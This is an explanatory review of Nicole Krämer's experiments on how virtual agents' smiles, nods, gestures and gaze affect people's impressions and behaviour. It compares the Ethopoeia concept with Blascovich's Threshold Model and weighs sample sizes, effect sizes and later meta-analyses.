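# Nicole Krämer's experiments on the body language of virtual agents and how people respond to it

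## What did Krämer set out to test, and why use virtual agents?

Nicole Krämer is a social psychologist who studies how people respond to virtual agents, which are animated, human-like characters controlled by a computer program and shown on a screen or in virtual reality. According to the Universität Duisburg-Essen's profile page *Prof. Dr. Nicole Krämer*, she has been professor of social psychology, media and communication there since 2007, after nine years in Gary Bente's psychology department at the University of Cologne, where she and Bente developed computer animation as a method for studying body language. The agents in her later experiments came mainly from two computer scientists, Stefan Kopp of Bielefeld University and Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California.

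Krämer set out to learn which of an agent's movements change what people think of it and how they behave towards it, and why people respond socially to something they know is a machine. A single experiment can address both questions. For example, Krämer and Kopp's group varied how much an agent smiled and observed whether people smiled back (2013).

To find out why people respond socially to virtual agents, researchers often compare an agent with an avatar, an animated character that represents a real person, who controls it. Because the two can look and move exactly alike, an experimenter can change what people believe about a character without changing the character itself.

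### What a nod or a smile means

In these experiments, a nonverbal cue is a visible signal other than words, such as a smile, nod, glance or gesture. A cue can have several meanings and can share a meaning with other cues. Its effect depends on who shows it, the situation, and the words and other movements that accompany it. In *Nonverbal Communication*, a chapter for a 2008 US National Research Council volume, Krämer therefore considers mistaken the hope of many researchers in the 1960s and 1970s that they could match each cue to an emotion or personality trait, so that a trained observer could read people from their body language.

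Her best illustration comes from the Soviet film director Lev Kuleshov, who cut the same neutral shot of an actor's face together with a dead woman's body, a little girl playing or a pot of soup. Viewers saw terror, joy or contentment in the face, although it had not changed. A person's other movements also affect how people read an expression. Siegfried Frey and colleagues found in 1983 that people judge the Mona Lisa's smile differently depending on the sideways tilt of her head.

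Timing matters as much as context. In 2005, Eva Krumhuber and Arvid Kappas used computer-generated smiles that differed only in their dynamics to show that whether people think a smile is genuine depends partly on how it unfolds. Krämer used software to speed up the head movements of animated figures in recorded conversations and asked observers for their impressions. The faster movements improved impressions in casual conversations but worsened them in conversations about a conflict. She, Bente and a colleague later changed the figures' gestures instead of their head movements. These changes were larger but affected impressions less, so the size of a movement is evidently a poor guide to its effect.

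With Bente, Krämer sorts the work that cues do into three functions:

- Discourse functions tie a movement to what the speaker is saying. Pointing at a door while saying "that one" is an example.
- Dialogue functions help people to take turns. A speaker may look up at the listener at the end of a sentence to hand over the floor.
- Socioemotional functions affect how people judge each other and the mood between them, as a smile does when it makes a stranger seem friendly.

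The same movement can serve more than one of these functions. A listener's nod supports the dialogue by keeping the speaker going, but it can also come across as warmth or submission.

Krämer treats nonverbal communication as largely automatic. People produce and perceive most of it without noticing, even when it serves a social purpose such as making a good impression. A questionnaire may therefore miss part of an agent's influence, so it makes sense to record what people do in front of an agent as well as ask what they think of it.

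### Changing one cue at a time

If the effect of a smile depends on everything around it, a fair test has to change only the smile. Human actors cannot do this reliably. Lewis, Derlega and colleagues (1997), whose study Krämer cites, told their helpers either to touch another person or not to, and to keep the rest of their behaviour the same. But the helpers who touched made more nervous gestures and fewer expressive hand gestures than those who did not, so any difference in how people responded could have come from the gestures rather than the touch.

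Earlier researchers had tried to avoid the problem by using photographs, drawings and wooden manikins, but these could not show how a movement unfolds. Film of real people can, but the person's appearance may also affect how viewers judge the movement. *Deciphering the secret code* (Bente, Senokozlieva and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1976 experiment in which white participants judged the same behaviour as more violent when a black person performed it. With animated figures, researchers can show movement while giving every figure the same body, and can change one movement without altering the others.

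In Cologne, researchers began with a video of two people talking. A coder noted the position of each part of the body at fixed intervals, typically every half second, and software turned these notes into the movements of a three-dimensional figure. Because the movements were stored as numbers, a researcher could edit them, for example by speeding up only the head. Bente and colleagues estimated that the notation could take up to 200 times as long as the video and the fine-tuning for animation another 100 times, for a total of up to five hours of work per minute of conversation. Sensors attached to the body were quicker and more precise, but they were obtrusive and could rarely be used in natural settings.

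All of this is useful only if people judge an animated figure roughly as they would judge the person behind it. Bente, Krämer and two colleagues tested this in 2001. They transferred the movements of people on video to animated figures and showed both versions without speech. According to Krämer, ratings of the figures did not differ from ratings of the people, even though, as Bente and colleagues note, the figures had no facial expressions. A companion pilot study by the same team, *Transcript-based computer animation of movement*, also recorded where observers looked. They looked less at the figures' faces than at the faces on video, but formed much the same impressions.

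This is good evidence for posture, gestures and head movements. It is weaker evidence for smiles, because a figure with a motionless face cannot be used to test whether people read an animated smile as they read a real one. A finding of no difference also depends on how sensitive the ratings were, and a small study can miss a modest difference.

For faces, Krämer turned to a brain-imaging experiment by the psychiatrist Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues, *Being with virtual others* (2006). Participants in a scanner watched virtual characters who looked either at them or at somebody else. The characters then showed either an expression people use to greet or approach someone or an arbitrary facial movement. The social expressions produced more activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in thinking about other people, while the arbitrary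 movements produced more in the middle temporal gyrus, at the side of the brain.

Schilbach, Helmert and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *Neural Correlates, Visual Attention and Facial Expression during Social Interaction*. Eighteen men each saw 100 clips of seven and a half seconds. In every clip a character walked in, turned, made its facial movement and walked off. The social expressions were smiles, winks and quick raises of the eyebrows, alone or combined; the arbitrary ones included biting the lip and puffing out the cheeks. After each clip the men rated how strongly the character had tried to make contact, from 1 (a strong feeling of contact) to 4 (none). When the character faced them, the average was 1.54 for the social expressions and 3.23 for the arbitrary movements. These averages exclude one man who kept answering the questions wrongly.

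Krämer takes the scans to mean that social expressions on a virtual face activate the same brain regions as interaction between humans. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared virtual faces with each other, not with human faces, and the link between these regions and human interaction comes from other studies. It does show that people's ratings and brain activity differ between meaningful and meaningless expressions on an animated face.

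Krämer herself notes that both lines of evidence are also limited because the participants were only observers. Even when a character in the scanner experiment looked straight at a man and smiled, nothing he did could change what happened next. In a conversation, people have to judge their partner and act at the same time, and each affects the other. To study that, Krämer needed characters that could respond.

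### Max and the Rapport Agent

Max, the agent that Kopp and his colleagues developed in Bielefeld, can hold a conversation without a human operator. Its software selects each sentence and generates the matching movements. This made Max suitable for experiments in which people talk with an agent and researchers vary part of its behaviour between groups.

Gratch's group at the Institute for Creative Technologies in Los Angeles built the Rapport Agent for the narrower task of playing the listener while a person tells a story. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. A microphone picks up the speaker's voice, and software extracts its pitch and loudness. A stereo camera tracks the position of the speaker's head and detects nods and shakes. The program uses these signals to time the animated figure's brief nods and posture shifts,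 without understanding the story.

The Rapport Agent's designers followed a psychological account in which rapport consists of mutual attention, positive feeling and coordination between two people. The agent works only on coordination, but earlier evaluations had found that it could create a feeling of rapport comparable to that of a face-to-face conversation. It also suited Krämer's purposes because the researchers could switch off its nods without otherwise changing the blinking, breathing figure.

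### Why respond socially to a machine?

One existing explanation was that people respond socially to agents because the technology is new to them. Others were that they lack knowledge or experience, or that they are really addressing the programmer. Von der Pütten and colleagues set these aside. Healthy adults show the effects too, and Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, had already tested the idea about the programmer and found evidence against it. Novelty was harder to rule out, because doing so would have meant placing agents in ordinary households for weeks, and most systems of the time were not robust enough. The team therefore concentrated on two more detailed theories.

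Nass and his colleagues used the term Ethopoeia for the idea that social cues automatically trigger social responses to computers, even in people who know they are dealing with a machine. Slight cues can be enough, such as using language, responding to what someone has just done, or filling a role usually held by people. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when it asked for the rating than when another computer did, much as they might to spare a person's feelings. Nass's participants denied treating computers socially and called such behaviour inappropriate. Nass and Byron Reeves attributed this contradiction to evolution, arguing that the human brain developed in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, and that people still respond by default as if this were true.

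The original Ethopoeia concept does not cover whether a more lifelike machine should have more influence. Nass and Youngme Moon later suggested that it should. Under this version, which von der Pütten and colleagues call the revised Ethopoeia concept, any social cue will produce some response, and additional human-like cues will produce more or stronger responses.

The social psychologist Jim Blascovich took a different view in his Threshold Model of Social Influence. According to the model, a character influences people socially once they feel that they are having a meaningful exchange with someone, and this feeling depends on agency and behavioural realism. In these experiments, agency means whether participants are told that a person or a program controls the character. Behavioural realism is how closely the character's behaviour resembles that of a person. A high level of one makes up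 for a low level of the other, so a character that people believe is controlled by a human will influence them even if it behaves unrealistically. As von der Pütten and colleagues describe the model, a character that people believe is controlled by a program must behave so realistically that they cannot tell it from one under human control.

Testing these ideas requires four groups of people, who see either realistic or unrealistic behaviour and believe it comes from either a human or a program. The original Ethopoeia concept predicts equally strong social responses in all four groups. The revised concept predicts stronger responses to realistic behaviour, whatever people believe about who is in control. Blascovich's Threshold Model predicts weaker responses in only one group, the people who see unrealistic behaviour and believe it comes from a program. The last two predictions differ most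 clearly when people believe they are dealing with a human. More realistic behaviour should then strengthen the response under the revised concept, but make little difference under the Threshold Model.

Reports of such experiments often use four statistical terms. In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one condition, so the researchers compare different groups of people. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others, such as the effect of nodding averaged over people who believe they are interacting with a human and people who believe they are interacting with a program. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when this value is below .05. Partial eta squared measures the size of an effect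 by dividing the variation a factor accounts for by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so a value of .06 means that the factor accounts for 6 per cent of that sum.

The original Ethopoeia concept predicts that the groups will not differ. A p-value above .05 cannot establish this, because a real difference may have been too small for the experiment to detect. Von der Pütten and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of significant differences can support the concept but cannot verify it.

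## How do an agent's smiles and movements change what people think and do?

Krämer's early experiments on head movements and gestures used animated figures that only replayed edited recordings, so the figures were neither agents nor avatars. Because participants just watched them, the experiments could test only evaluation, meaning what people report about a character, usually in a questionnaire, rather than what they do in front of it.

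### Head movements and gestures

In two studies Krämer published in 2001, faster head movements improved people's impressions of the figures in casual conversations and worsened them in conflicts. Krämer attributes the difference to context, but this does not explain why a conflict would reverse the effect.

Bente found in 1984 that people moved their heads more than usual when they exerted coercive power, based on the ability to punish, or expert power, based on recognised expertise. They moved their heads less than average when they relied on referent power, based on the respect and esteem of others. Someone watching an argument might therefore take frequent head movement as a sign of pressure.

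Krämer's results from 1997 complicate this explanation. People who behaved coercively made fewer up-and-down head movements, and people who relied on respect made more. The direction of a movement evidently matters as well as the total amount. Speeding up all head movements increases nodding too, so the 2001 studies cannot show which movements the observers liked or disliked.

Gestures mattered less than head movements when Krämer, Tietz and Bente changed them in 2003. This is surprising because Bernieri and colleagues had found in 1996 that gesturing and general expressiveness best predicted rapport between people, and that observers considered people who gestured and talked a lot sociable, dominant and motivated.

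The two findings are compatible. People who gesture a lot may also talk more, smile more or have more to say, and observers may be responding to any of these, whereas Krämer, Tietz and Bente changed only the gestures. If much of the apparent effect of gestures comes from what usually accompanies them, adding more gestures to an agent will help less than research on human conversation suggests.

### Dominance and gaze

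A designer who wants an agent to seem dominant or cooperative faces a similar problem. In her review of research on people, Krämer lists cues that observers have associated with dominance, including a stern face with lowered brows and no smile, and frequent, expansive gestures. Some researchers add leaning back or holding the arms asymmetrically, but other studies have failed to confirm most of these signs of relaxation.

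Researchers also disagree about whether smiling makes a person look submissive. If it does, a smile that makes an agent seem friendlier could also make it seem less authoritative, and a questionnaire that combined the two judgements might show no change.

Gaze is harder still, because the amount of it has no fixed meaning. Some studies found that dominant people look at others more, while others found that submissive people do. Later researchers reconciled the results by separating speaking from listening. Dominant people do relatively more of their looking while they speak, and are free to look away while they listen. Exline and colleagues (1975) found that cadets in a military organisation who paid visual attention to low-status people received low status ratings themselves. An agent's gaze would therefore have to change with its role in the conversation.

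By 2005, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues had found that a virtual character had more social influence when they artificially increased its gaze at its partner. Their characters were avatars, which represent real people, so the experiment doesn't show whether increased gaze also works for a character that people know is a program. Another limitation is that most of the research on dominance comes from the United States and Europe. Eye contact that seems confident there can seem rude in cultures that teach people to avoid it.

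### Raised eyebrows and self-touching

In *The Effects of an Embodied Conversational Agent's Nonverbal Behavior on User's Evaluation*, Krämer, Simons and Kopp (2007) had people talk with the agent Max instead of watching it. This let them study mimicry, which means copying a partner's behaviour, usually without intending to.

Fifty people each talked with one of four versions of Max. One version raised its eyebrows, one made self-touching gestures, one did both, and one did neither. The researchers compared how the groups experienced and evaluated the conversation, and analysed the participants' movements for signs of copying.

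Krämer, Simons and Kopp found that people experienced and evaluated the virtual agent Max more positively when it used self-touching gestures and less positively when it raised its eyebrows. Neither movement affected the participants' own nonverbal behaviour.

The evaluations are surprising. People often take self-touching as a sign of nervousness, so one would not expect it to make an agent more appealing. A quick raise of the eyebrows, by contrast, is a greeting in many cultures, and men in Schilbach's scanner experiment rated it, among other expressions, as an attempt to make contact.

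Nicole Chovil showed in 1991 that the meaning of an eyebrow movement during a conversation depends on the words around it. The movement can stress a word, mark a question, show that a listener is paying attention, or express surprise or disbelief, but it is not a greeting at that point. If Max raised his eyebrows just after a person had told him something, the person could have felt doubted. Self-touching is less closely tied to the words, so it is less likely to give that impression, and it may have made Max look less stiff.

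Both explanations are guesses made after the fact. An experimenter could test the first by having Max make the same eyebrow movement on a stressed word for one group and after the participant's answers for another. If the explanation is right, only the second version should make him less popular.

The absence of mimicry is also unexpected. Kopp's review of research on conversation, *Social Resonance and Embodied Coordination in Face-to-Face Conversation with Artificial Interlocutors*, lists posture, facial expressions and mannerisms among the things people match in each other. One proposed explanation is that seeing a movement activates the parts of the brain that would produce it, and that some of this activation leads to actual movement. If so, people should copy a self-touch as readily as any other movement. Kopp also notes that mimicry between people is selective, so a single failure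 to find it does not rule out this explanation.

### Smiling back

In the best-known experiment in this line of work, *Smile and the world will smile with you*, Krämer, Kopp and colleagues (2013) tested whether people return an agent's smile. They chose mimicry because people often mimic each other and it seems an especially good sign that a situation is social.

Each of 104 participants made small talk for eight minutes with an agent that never smiled, smiled occasionally, or smiled frequently. Participants smiled longer when the agent was smiling, but its smiles had no distinct effect on how they evaluated it.

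Participants with a smiling agent smiled longer, and comparing them with the group whose agent never smiled shows that something about the agent's smile caused this. People also smile when they find talking to an animated figure funny or embarrassing, but participants in all three groups talked to one, so that cannot explain the difference.

The participants talked only with an agent, so the experiment shows that people respond to an agent's smile, but not whether they respond as strongly as they would to a person's. Its results fit both Ethopoeia and, if the agent behaved realistically enough, the Threshold Model.

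Krämer and Kopp tested whether people mimic the agent Max in a 2007 paper with "Behavioral Mimicry" in its title. Krämer and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2013 that nobody had yet tested whether people mimic an artificial agent. The smile experiment may have begun soon after the 2007 study. Lecture slides from Bielefeld University (2008) list facial mimicry among the effects of embodied agents and cite a manuscript that Sommer, Krämer and Kopp were then preparing, probably an early version of the smile paper.

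Before the 2013 paper, Krämer's group had looked for mimicry of other movements and found none. The paper's summary omits this, which makes the evidence look stronger, because a reader would take the positive result to come from the first test of the question.

### Did people copy the smile or answer it?

In the 2007 experiment, Max's movements changed what people thought of him but not how they moved. In the 2013 experiment, by contrast, the agent's smiles changed how much people smiled but had no distinct effect on what they thought of it.

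Sample size could explain part of this, because the 2007 experiment may have been too small to detect some mimicry. If its groups were equal, each test compared about 25 people who saw a behaviour with about 25 who did not. An experiment of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.) In 2013, comparing the unsmiling group with the two smiling groups combined would have given the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

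But sample size cannot explain why the experiments' results for evaluations differed, because the smaller experiment found an effect and the larger one did not. The 2007 effects may have been partly luck. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, a difference has to reach almost 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so a small study that finds an effect is likely to exaggerate it. Alternatively, eyebrow raising and self-touching may really affect evaluations more than smiling does. Only a repetition with more people could show which explanation is right.

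The type of cue better explains the difference in behaviour. A smile invites a response, unlike a raised eyebrow or a scratched arm. Krämer's own review cites evidence that smiling back is partly a social custom. Alexander and Babad reported in 1981 that people in the United States expect a stranger to return a smile, whereas in Israel this was uncommon. Someone following such a custom is replying to the smile and not necessarily copying it, though the two look the same on video.

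People returned smiles but did not copy Max's self-touching, which suggests that they were replying to the agent rather than automatically copying its movements. However, these results come from separate experiments with different numbers of participants and different measures. A stronger test would vary smiling and self-touching in the same experiment.

A study Krämer's group carried out between the two also suggests that people reply to agents. Von der Pütten, Reipen and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Different Embodied Agent-Feedback on Users´ Behavior*, had 70 people make small talk with Max for ten minutes. Max gave some participants emotional feedback, including smiles and compliments, and only signalled to the others whether he had understood what they said.

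Many participants treated Max much as they would a person, for example by greeting him before he spoke or waving goodbye. Those who received emotional feedback also paid more compliments and said "Thank you!" and similar phrases more often. Thanking someone for a compliment is a reply rather than imitation. However, the study cannot show what the smiles contributed, because they came with the compliments, and a compliment alone is enough to make a polite person say thank you.

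People may also have smiled longer because they were amused. The unsmiling group rules out amusement at simply talking to an agent, but people may have found the smile itself comical. Testing this would require another group whose agent made an equally noticeable facial movement with no social meaning. Schilbach's team had already used such movements, including puffed-out cheeks, in the scanner. If people smiled as long at puffed cheeks as at a smile, amusement would be the better explanation.

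Timing could also help distinguish people who are returning the agent's smile from people who are enjoying the whole situation. A returned smile should begin shortly after the agent's, while someone enjoying the situation could smile at any point. The total length of a person's smiles cannot show this difference. Krämer's 2008 review makes a related point about research on mimicry between people. Totals can hide two patterns that Cappella and Planalp found when they followed conversations moment by moment: partners sometimes matched each other and sometimes compensated, doing less of something when the other did more.

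Even precise timing would not show whether people smile back automatically, because a polite smile can be quick and habitual, or it can be deliberate. Kopp discusses the same difficulty in language research, where people adopt a computer's words and sentence structures as much as a human partner's, or even more. In a review he cites, Holly Branigan and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wish to be understood by a machine of limited ability. But people also adapt to a computer's speech rate and pauses, which Kopp takes as a sign that automatic processes contribute. A wish to be understood is a less likely reason for returning a smile, since a smile does little to make a sentence clearer, but courtesy is still a possible reason.

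### Why did longer smiles not mean better ratings?

Much of the research on human conversation suggests that people who smile more at a partner should also like that partner more. Harald Wallbott even defined mimicry as a tendency to behave like people we evaluate positively or who we hope will evaluate us positively. Other researchers have found that mimicry makes conversations smoother and increases liking.

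A theory of facial feedback suggests that people who see a smile automatically copy it, and that moving their facial muscles then produces some of the feeling that normally goes with smiling. If this had happened in the 2013 experiment, the participants with a smiling agent should have felt happier, and they might have attributed some of that feeling to the agent.

Even between people, smiling back does not reliably go with feeling happier. Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues had participants talk to a member of the research team over what appeared to be a live video call. The team member either smiled radiantly or kept a neutral face throughout. Face-analysis software detected more activity in the muscle characteristic of genuine smiles when the partner smiled, but the two groups did not differ in how jovial they said they felt.

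In both Krämer's experiment and the study by Mui and colleagues, people's faces responded to a smile, but their questionnaire answers showed no clear effect. This makes it less likely that Krämer's result arose because the partner was a machine. The comparison is imperfect because Mui and colleagues asked participants about their own mood, while Krämer's group asked them about the agent.

People may smile back at an agent without liking it more for several reasons. They may do so out of courtesy, which doesn't require them to like the agent and gives them no new reason to. They may also not notice how much they or the agent smile, and so leave it out of their judgement. Or they may judge an agent mainly by what it says, especially when its conversation is clumsy. The 2007 experiment counts against this last explanation, because people there were also talking with an agent, and its eyebrow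 movements and self-touching still affected how they evaluated it.

The agent's smiles may have slightly changed people's opinion of it. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. So the finding that people smiled longer is more certain than the finding that their opinion of the agent stayed the same.

In his account of conversation, Kopp distinguishes coordination of behaviour, such as mimicry, from coordination of beliefs and of attitudes. The three usually support one another, and Kopp argues that people feel in tune with a partner only when all three work together. The participants in 2013 coordinated their behaviour with the agent's, but their attitude towards it did not clearly change. A designer would therefore have needed both a measure of smiling and a questionnaire to detect people's response to the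 agent's smile without overestimating how much they liked it.

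## Does it matter whether people think a human is behind the character?

The 2013 smile experiment did not settle whether people respond differently to a character they think is a person. Krämer's and Gratch's groups had already studied this question in 2010, when von der Pütten and colleagues used the Rapport Agent to compare the Ethopoeia concept with the Threshold Model.

### One character, two descriptions

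The researchers recruited 83 adults in Los Angeles through Craigslist. The experimenter told half of them that the character on the screen was a computer program and the other half that it would copy the movements of another participant in a different room. In fact, everyone faced the same female figure, run by the same software.

The figure asked three increasingly personal questions: what the participant's most special experience was the day before, which of their characteristics they were most proud of, and what the biggest disappointment of their life had been. It spoke in a woman's recorded voice so that people who expected a human would not hear a synthetic voice.

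The figure nodded for about half the people in each group. The software timed quick double nods to the participant's speech, and the experimenter triggered a slower single nod at the end of each answer. For the rest, the figure breathed, blinked and shifted its posture but never nodded, so it seemed to stare.

People who saw the nods spoke 226 words on average, compared with 119 for people who did not (p = .008, partial eta squared .085). They also reported more mutual awareness, the feeling that they and the character noticed each other (p = .035). But they rated the character as weaker and more naive (p = .018). Von der Pütten and colleagues suggest that a listener who nods at everything looks submissive.

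The number of words people spoke varied widely. Among those who saw nods, the standard deviation was 221 words, almost as large as the average. Since nobody can speak fewer than zero words, a few very talkative people must have pulled the average up, and they may account for much of the difference between the averages.

What people believed about the character had only one main effect. Those who thought it was a program reported feeling more scared or ashamed afterwards (p = .022). Belief did not significantly change how much people said, how intimate their answers were or how they rated the character. It also did not interact with nodding, although the Threshold Model predicts that it should.

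### A character or a text window

Both versions of the 2010 character had a face, a voice and a body, so even the one that never nodded offered plenty of social cues. In *Does Humanity Matter?* (2012), Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues therefore replaced the character with a text chat for half of their 90 participants. The questions were the same, and everyone answered aloud. Again, the experimenter told some people they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with another participant.

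The character affected three of about twenty measures. People who saw it reported more mutual awareness than those who used the chat (p < .001, partial eta squared .150), paid more attention to their partner (p = .010) and described their partner less negatively. This last effect was small (F = 4.516, p = .036). The paper's text mistakenly repeats the much stronger figures for mutual awareness, but its table gives the right ones.

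Belief affected only social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. On a seven-point scale, people who thought their partner was a human averaged 4.18, and those who thought it was a computer averaged 3.24 (p = .001, partial eta squared .112). Appel and colleagues suspect that the scale's wording caused the difference. It asks, for example, whether "the person" seems conscious and alive. Someone who has just heard that the partner is a computer may answer no because computers aren't conscious or alive, regardless of how the conversation felt.

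However, von der Pütten and colleagues used the same scale in 2010 and found no effect of belief. If the wording alone caused the difference in 2012, it should have caused one in 2010 too. Perhaps fewer people believed the cover story in the earlier experiment, but neither paper reports asking participants whether they believed it.

Appel and colleagues acknowledge that people may have paid more attention to the character than to the chat merely to avoid missing something, because written questions stayed on the screen and spoken ones did not. The two chats also differed in more than their description, since the supposedly human one displayed a message for 15 to 30 seconds that the other participant was typing.

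People said about as much to the text window as to the nodding character. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more social cues produce stronger responses, because even without nodding, the 2010 character offered far more cues than a chat window does. One possible explanation is that nodding mainly spares people the discomfort of a face that does not react, rather than encouraging them to talk.

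### Do the results favour the revised Ethopoeia concept?

Both teams concluded that social cues matter more than whether people believe a human is behind the character. In the 2010 experiment, the character's nodding affected three measures and belief affected one. In the 2012 experiment, the presence of a character affected three measures and belief again affected one. The revised Ethopoeia concept predicts that social cues affect people whatever they believe, and neither team found an interaction between cues and belief.

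Von der Pütten and colleagues also answered the objection that nodding was not realistic enough for an agent to reach Blascovich's threshold. They argued that, if so, the character should have had less influence on people who thought it was a program than on people who thought a human controlled it, whether or not it nodded. Belief should then have had a strong main effect.

Counting significant results is a weak way to choose between theories, as some illustrative calculations show. If a factor had no effect at all, twenty independent tests at the .05 level would still give one significant result on average. The single effect of belief in 2010 could easily be an accident of this kind. But three or more false positives would also turn up about 8 per cent of the time, so the effects of nodding are not secure either. (The real measures overlap, which makes these figures approximate.)

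The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard against false positives, divides the .05 significance limit by the number of tests. With twenty measures the limit becomes .0025, and no effect from 2010 meets it. In 2012, only the character's effect on mutual awareness and the effect of belief on social presence do. The correction is strict and can discard real effects, but it leaves the character and belief with one significant effect each, where the character had led three to one.

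The effect sizes do not clearly favour cues either. In the 2010 study, belief had a partial eta squared of .064 on the one measure it affected, while the three effects of nodding ranged from .055 to .085.

The lack of other belief effects proves little, because with about 41 people per group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations. An interaction would have been even harder to detect. If only the people who saw an unresponsive program had reacted less, their reactions would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations weaker for the interaction test to have the same chance of finding the effect. Comparing that group with the other three combined would have lowered the figure to about 0.7.

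An experiment can also find no difference because hardly anyone showed the behaviour in question. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* reports that believing a human was behind the virtual characters had no effect on whether people went along with their wrong answers, but only 4 of the 52 participants conformed at all.

### What larger bodies of evidence show

Combining many experiments makes smaller differences easier to detect. In 2015, *Avatars Versus Agents*, by Fox, Ahn and colleagues, combined studies comparing the two kinds of character and found that avatars generally had more social influence than agents. This contradicts the original Ethopoeia concept, which predicts no difference. One of the paper's six authors, Bailenson, had worked with Blascovich on several of the experiments behind the Threshold Model.

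Studies disagree more than the overall result suggests. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* reports that about half of the experiments it covers, including the one by Appel and colleagues, found more social presence when people thought a person controlled the character. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, also criticise the method used by Fox and colleagues, who pooled feelings, task performance and bodily reactions as if they all measured one thing.

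In 2023, Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 20 virtual-reality experiments with 911 participants. People who thought they were with an avatar, a character controlled by a human, reported more social presence than people who thought a computer controlled it, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They also evaluated the character more favourably, by 0.30 standard deviations. The meta-analysis showed no effect on behaviour.

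The difference in social presence that Appel and colleagues found is about 0.68 standard deviations, almost exactly the average in virtual reality, so it looks less unusual. An experiment with 41 people per group has only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 in evaluation, so the 2010 team would probably have missed an effect of that size.

Zhou and colleagues combined a broader set of 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which people dealt with either a human or a robot, virtual human or other machine that performed equally well. The results most relevant to Krämer's work are below. A negative value means a weaker response to the machine, and the interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

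| Response | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Liking the partner | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment | 22 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Social alignment includes matching a partner's words and movements, so it is the category closest to smiling back. Zhou and colleagues found positive evidence of similarity in this category, calculating that the data fit "no difference" about 19 times better than "some difference". For self-disclosure, which both of Krämer's experiments measured, the data fit "no difference" about 11 times better.

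People liked human partners more than machine partners by 0.54 standard deviations when the two looked different, but by only 0.06, no longer a significant difference, when they looked the same. In Krämer's 2010 experiment, everyone saw the same figure. People may like machines less mainly because of how machines look, rather than because of what they know about them. Felnhofer and colleagues' result for evaluation is evidence against this, though it is small and comes only from virtual reality.

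Belief can affect what people do without affecting what they report. Von der Pütten and colleagues describe an experiment in which Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had people answer questions from a computer with a recorded voice. Participants smiled more when they thought the interviewer was human, but they did not rate it differently. Krämer's group later measured smiling as well.

A possible explanation is that belief matters more when people have little else to respond to. Aharoni and Fridlund's interviewer had no face, while the Rapport Agent did. *How social opinion influences syntactic processing* describes work by Bergmann and colleagues on how far people adopt a partner's words and sentence structures. When participants only heard their partner, they adapted more to a supposed computer than to a supposed human. When they could also see the partner, their belief made no difference.

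If a visible character masks the effect of belief, that would explain why belief had weak effects in 2010, but not the 2012 results. Belief should then have mattered more in the text chat than with the character, and Appel and colleagues found no such interaction. With about 22 people in each of their four groups, however, they could have detected only a very large interaction.

Recent research on customer service suggests that people still distinguish between humans and machines. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, used 1,191 effect sizes to study why customers see automated agents less favourably than human staff. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) propose that an automated agent can seem both humanlike and machine-like to the people dealing with it. If so, a questionnaire that asks only about social presence doesn't measure the machine-like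 impression.

### Do people still treat computers as people?

The original Ethopoeia concept rests on experiments from the 1990s with ordinary desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the best known of them, the politeness experiment. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name of the research programme that Nass's group built on the idea.)

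A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In the original study, with about ten people per group, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. When Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, the ratings averaged 5.7 in both cases (d = −0.03, where d, like g, is a difference in standard deviations).

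Heyselaar concludes that the effect depends on novelty. A computer that commented on its own performance was unusual in the early 1990s but no longer is. On this view, people will also stop responding socially to virtual agents once they get used to them. This revives the novelty explanation, which von der Pütten and colleagues could not test.

But the replication cannot show that the effect has faded, because it may never have been as large as it seemed. The original difference was more than one and a half standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate, because each group had only ten people. By a rough calculation, Heyselaar's data are compatible with anything from a slight reversal to a politeness effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which rules out an effect as large as the original in people today.

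Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people were polite to both computers because they now assume computers are connected, and thought the first would have access to what they typed into the second. Other findings from Nass's group have not yet been repeated in the same way.

In 2009, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues reported a politeness effect for Max, a virtual agent. People rated him more favourably when he asked for the rating himself than when they filled in a paper questionnaire. That comparison mixes politeness with the difference between speaking to a character and writing on paper, so Heyselaar left out the original study's paper condition.

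Later papers have responded to Heyselaar by limiting or revising the theory. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, from 2026, accepts that the effect may hold only for emerging technology but predicts that it will apply to chatbots, which are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The novelty explanation makes the same prediction for now, and the two predictions will differ only as chatbots become ordinary.

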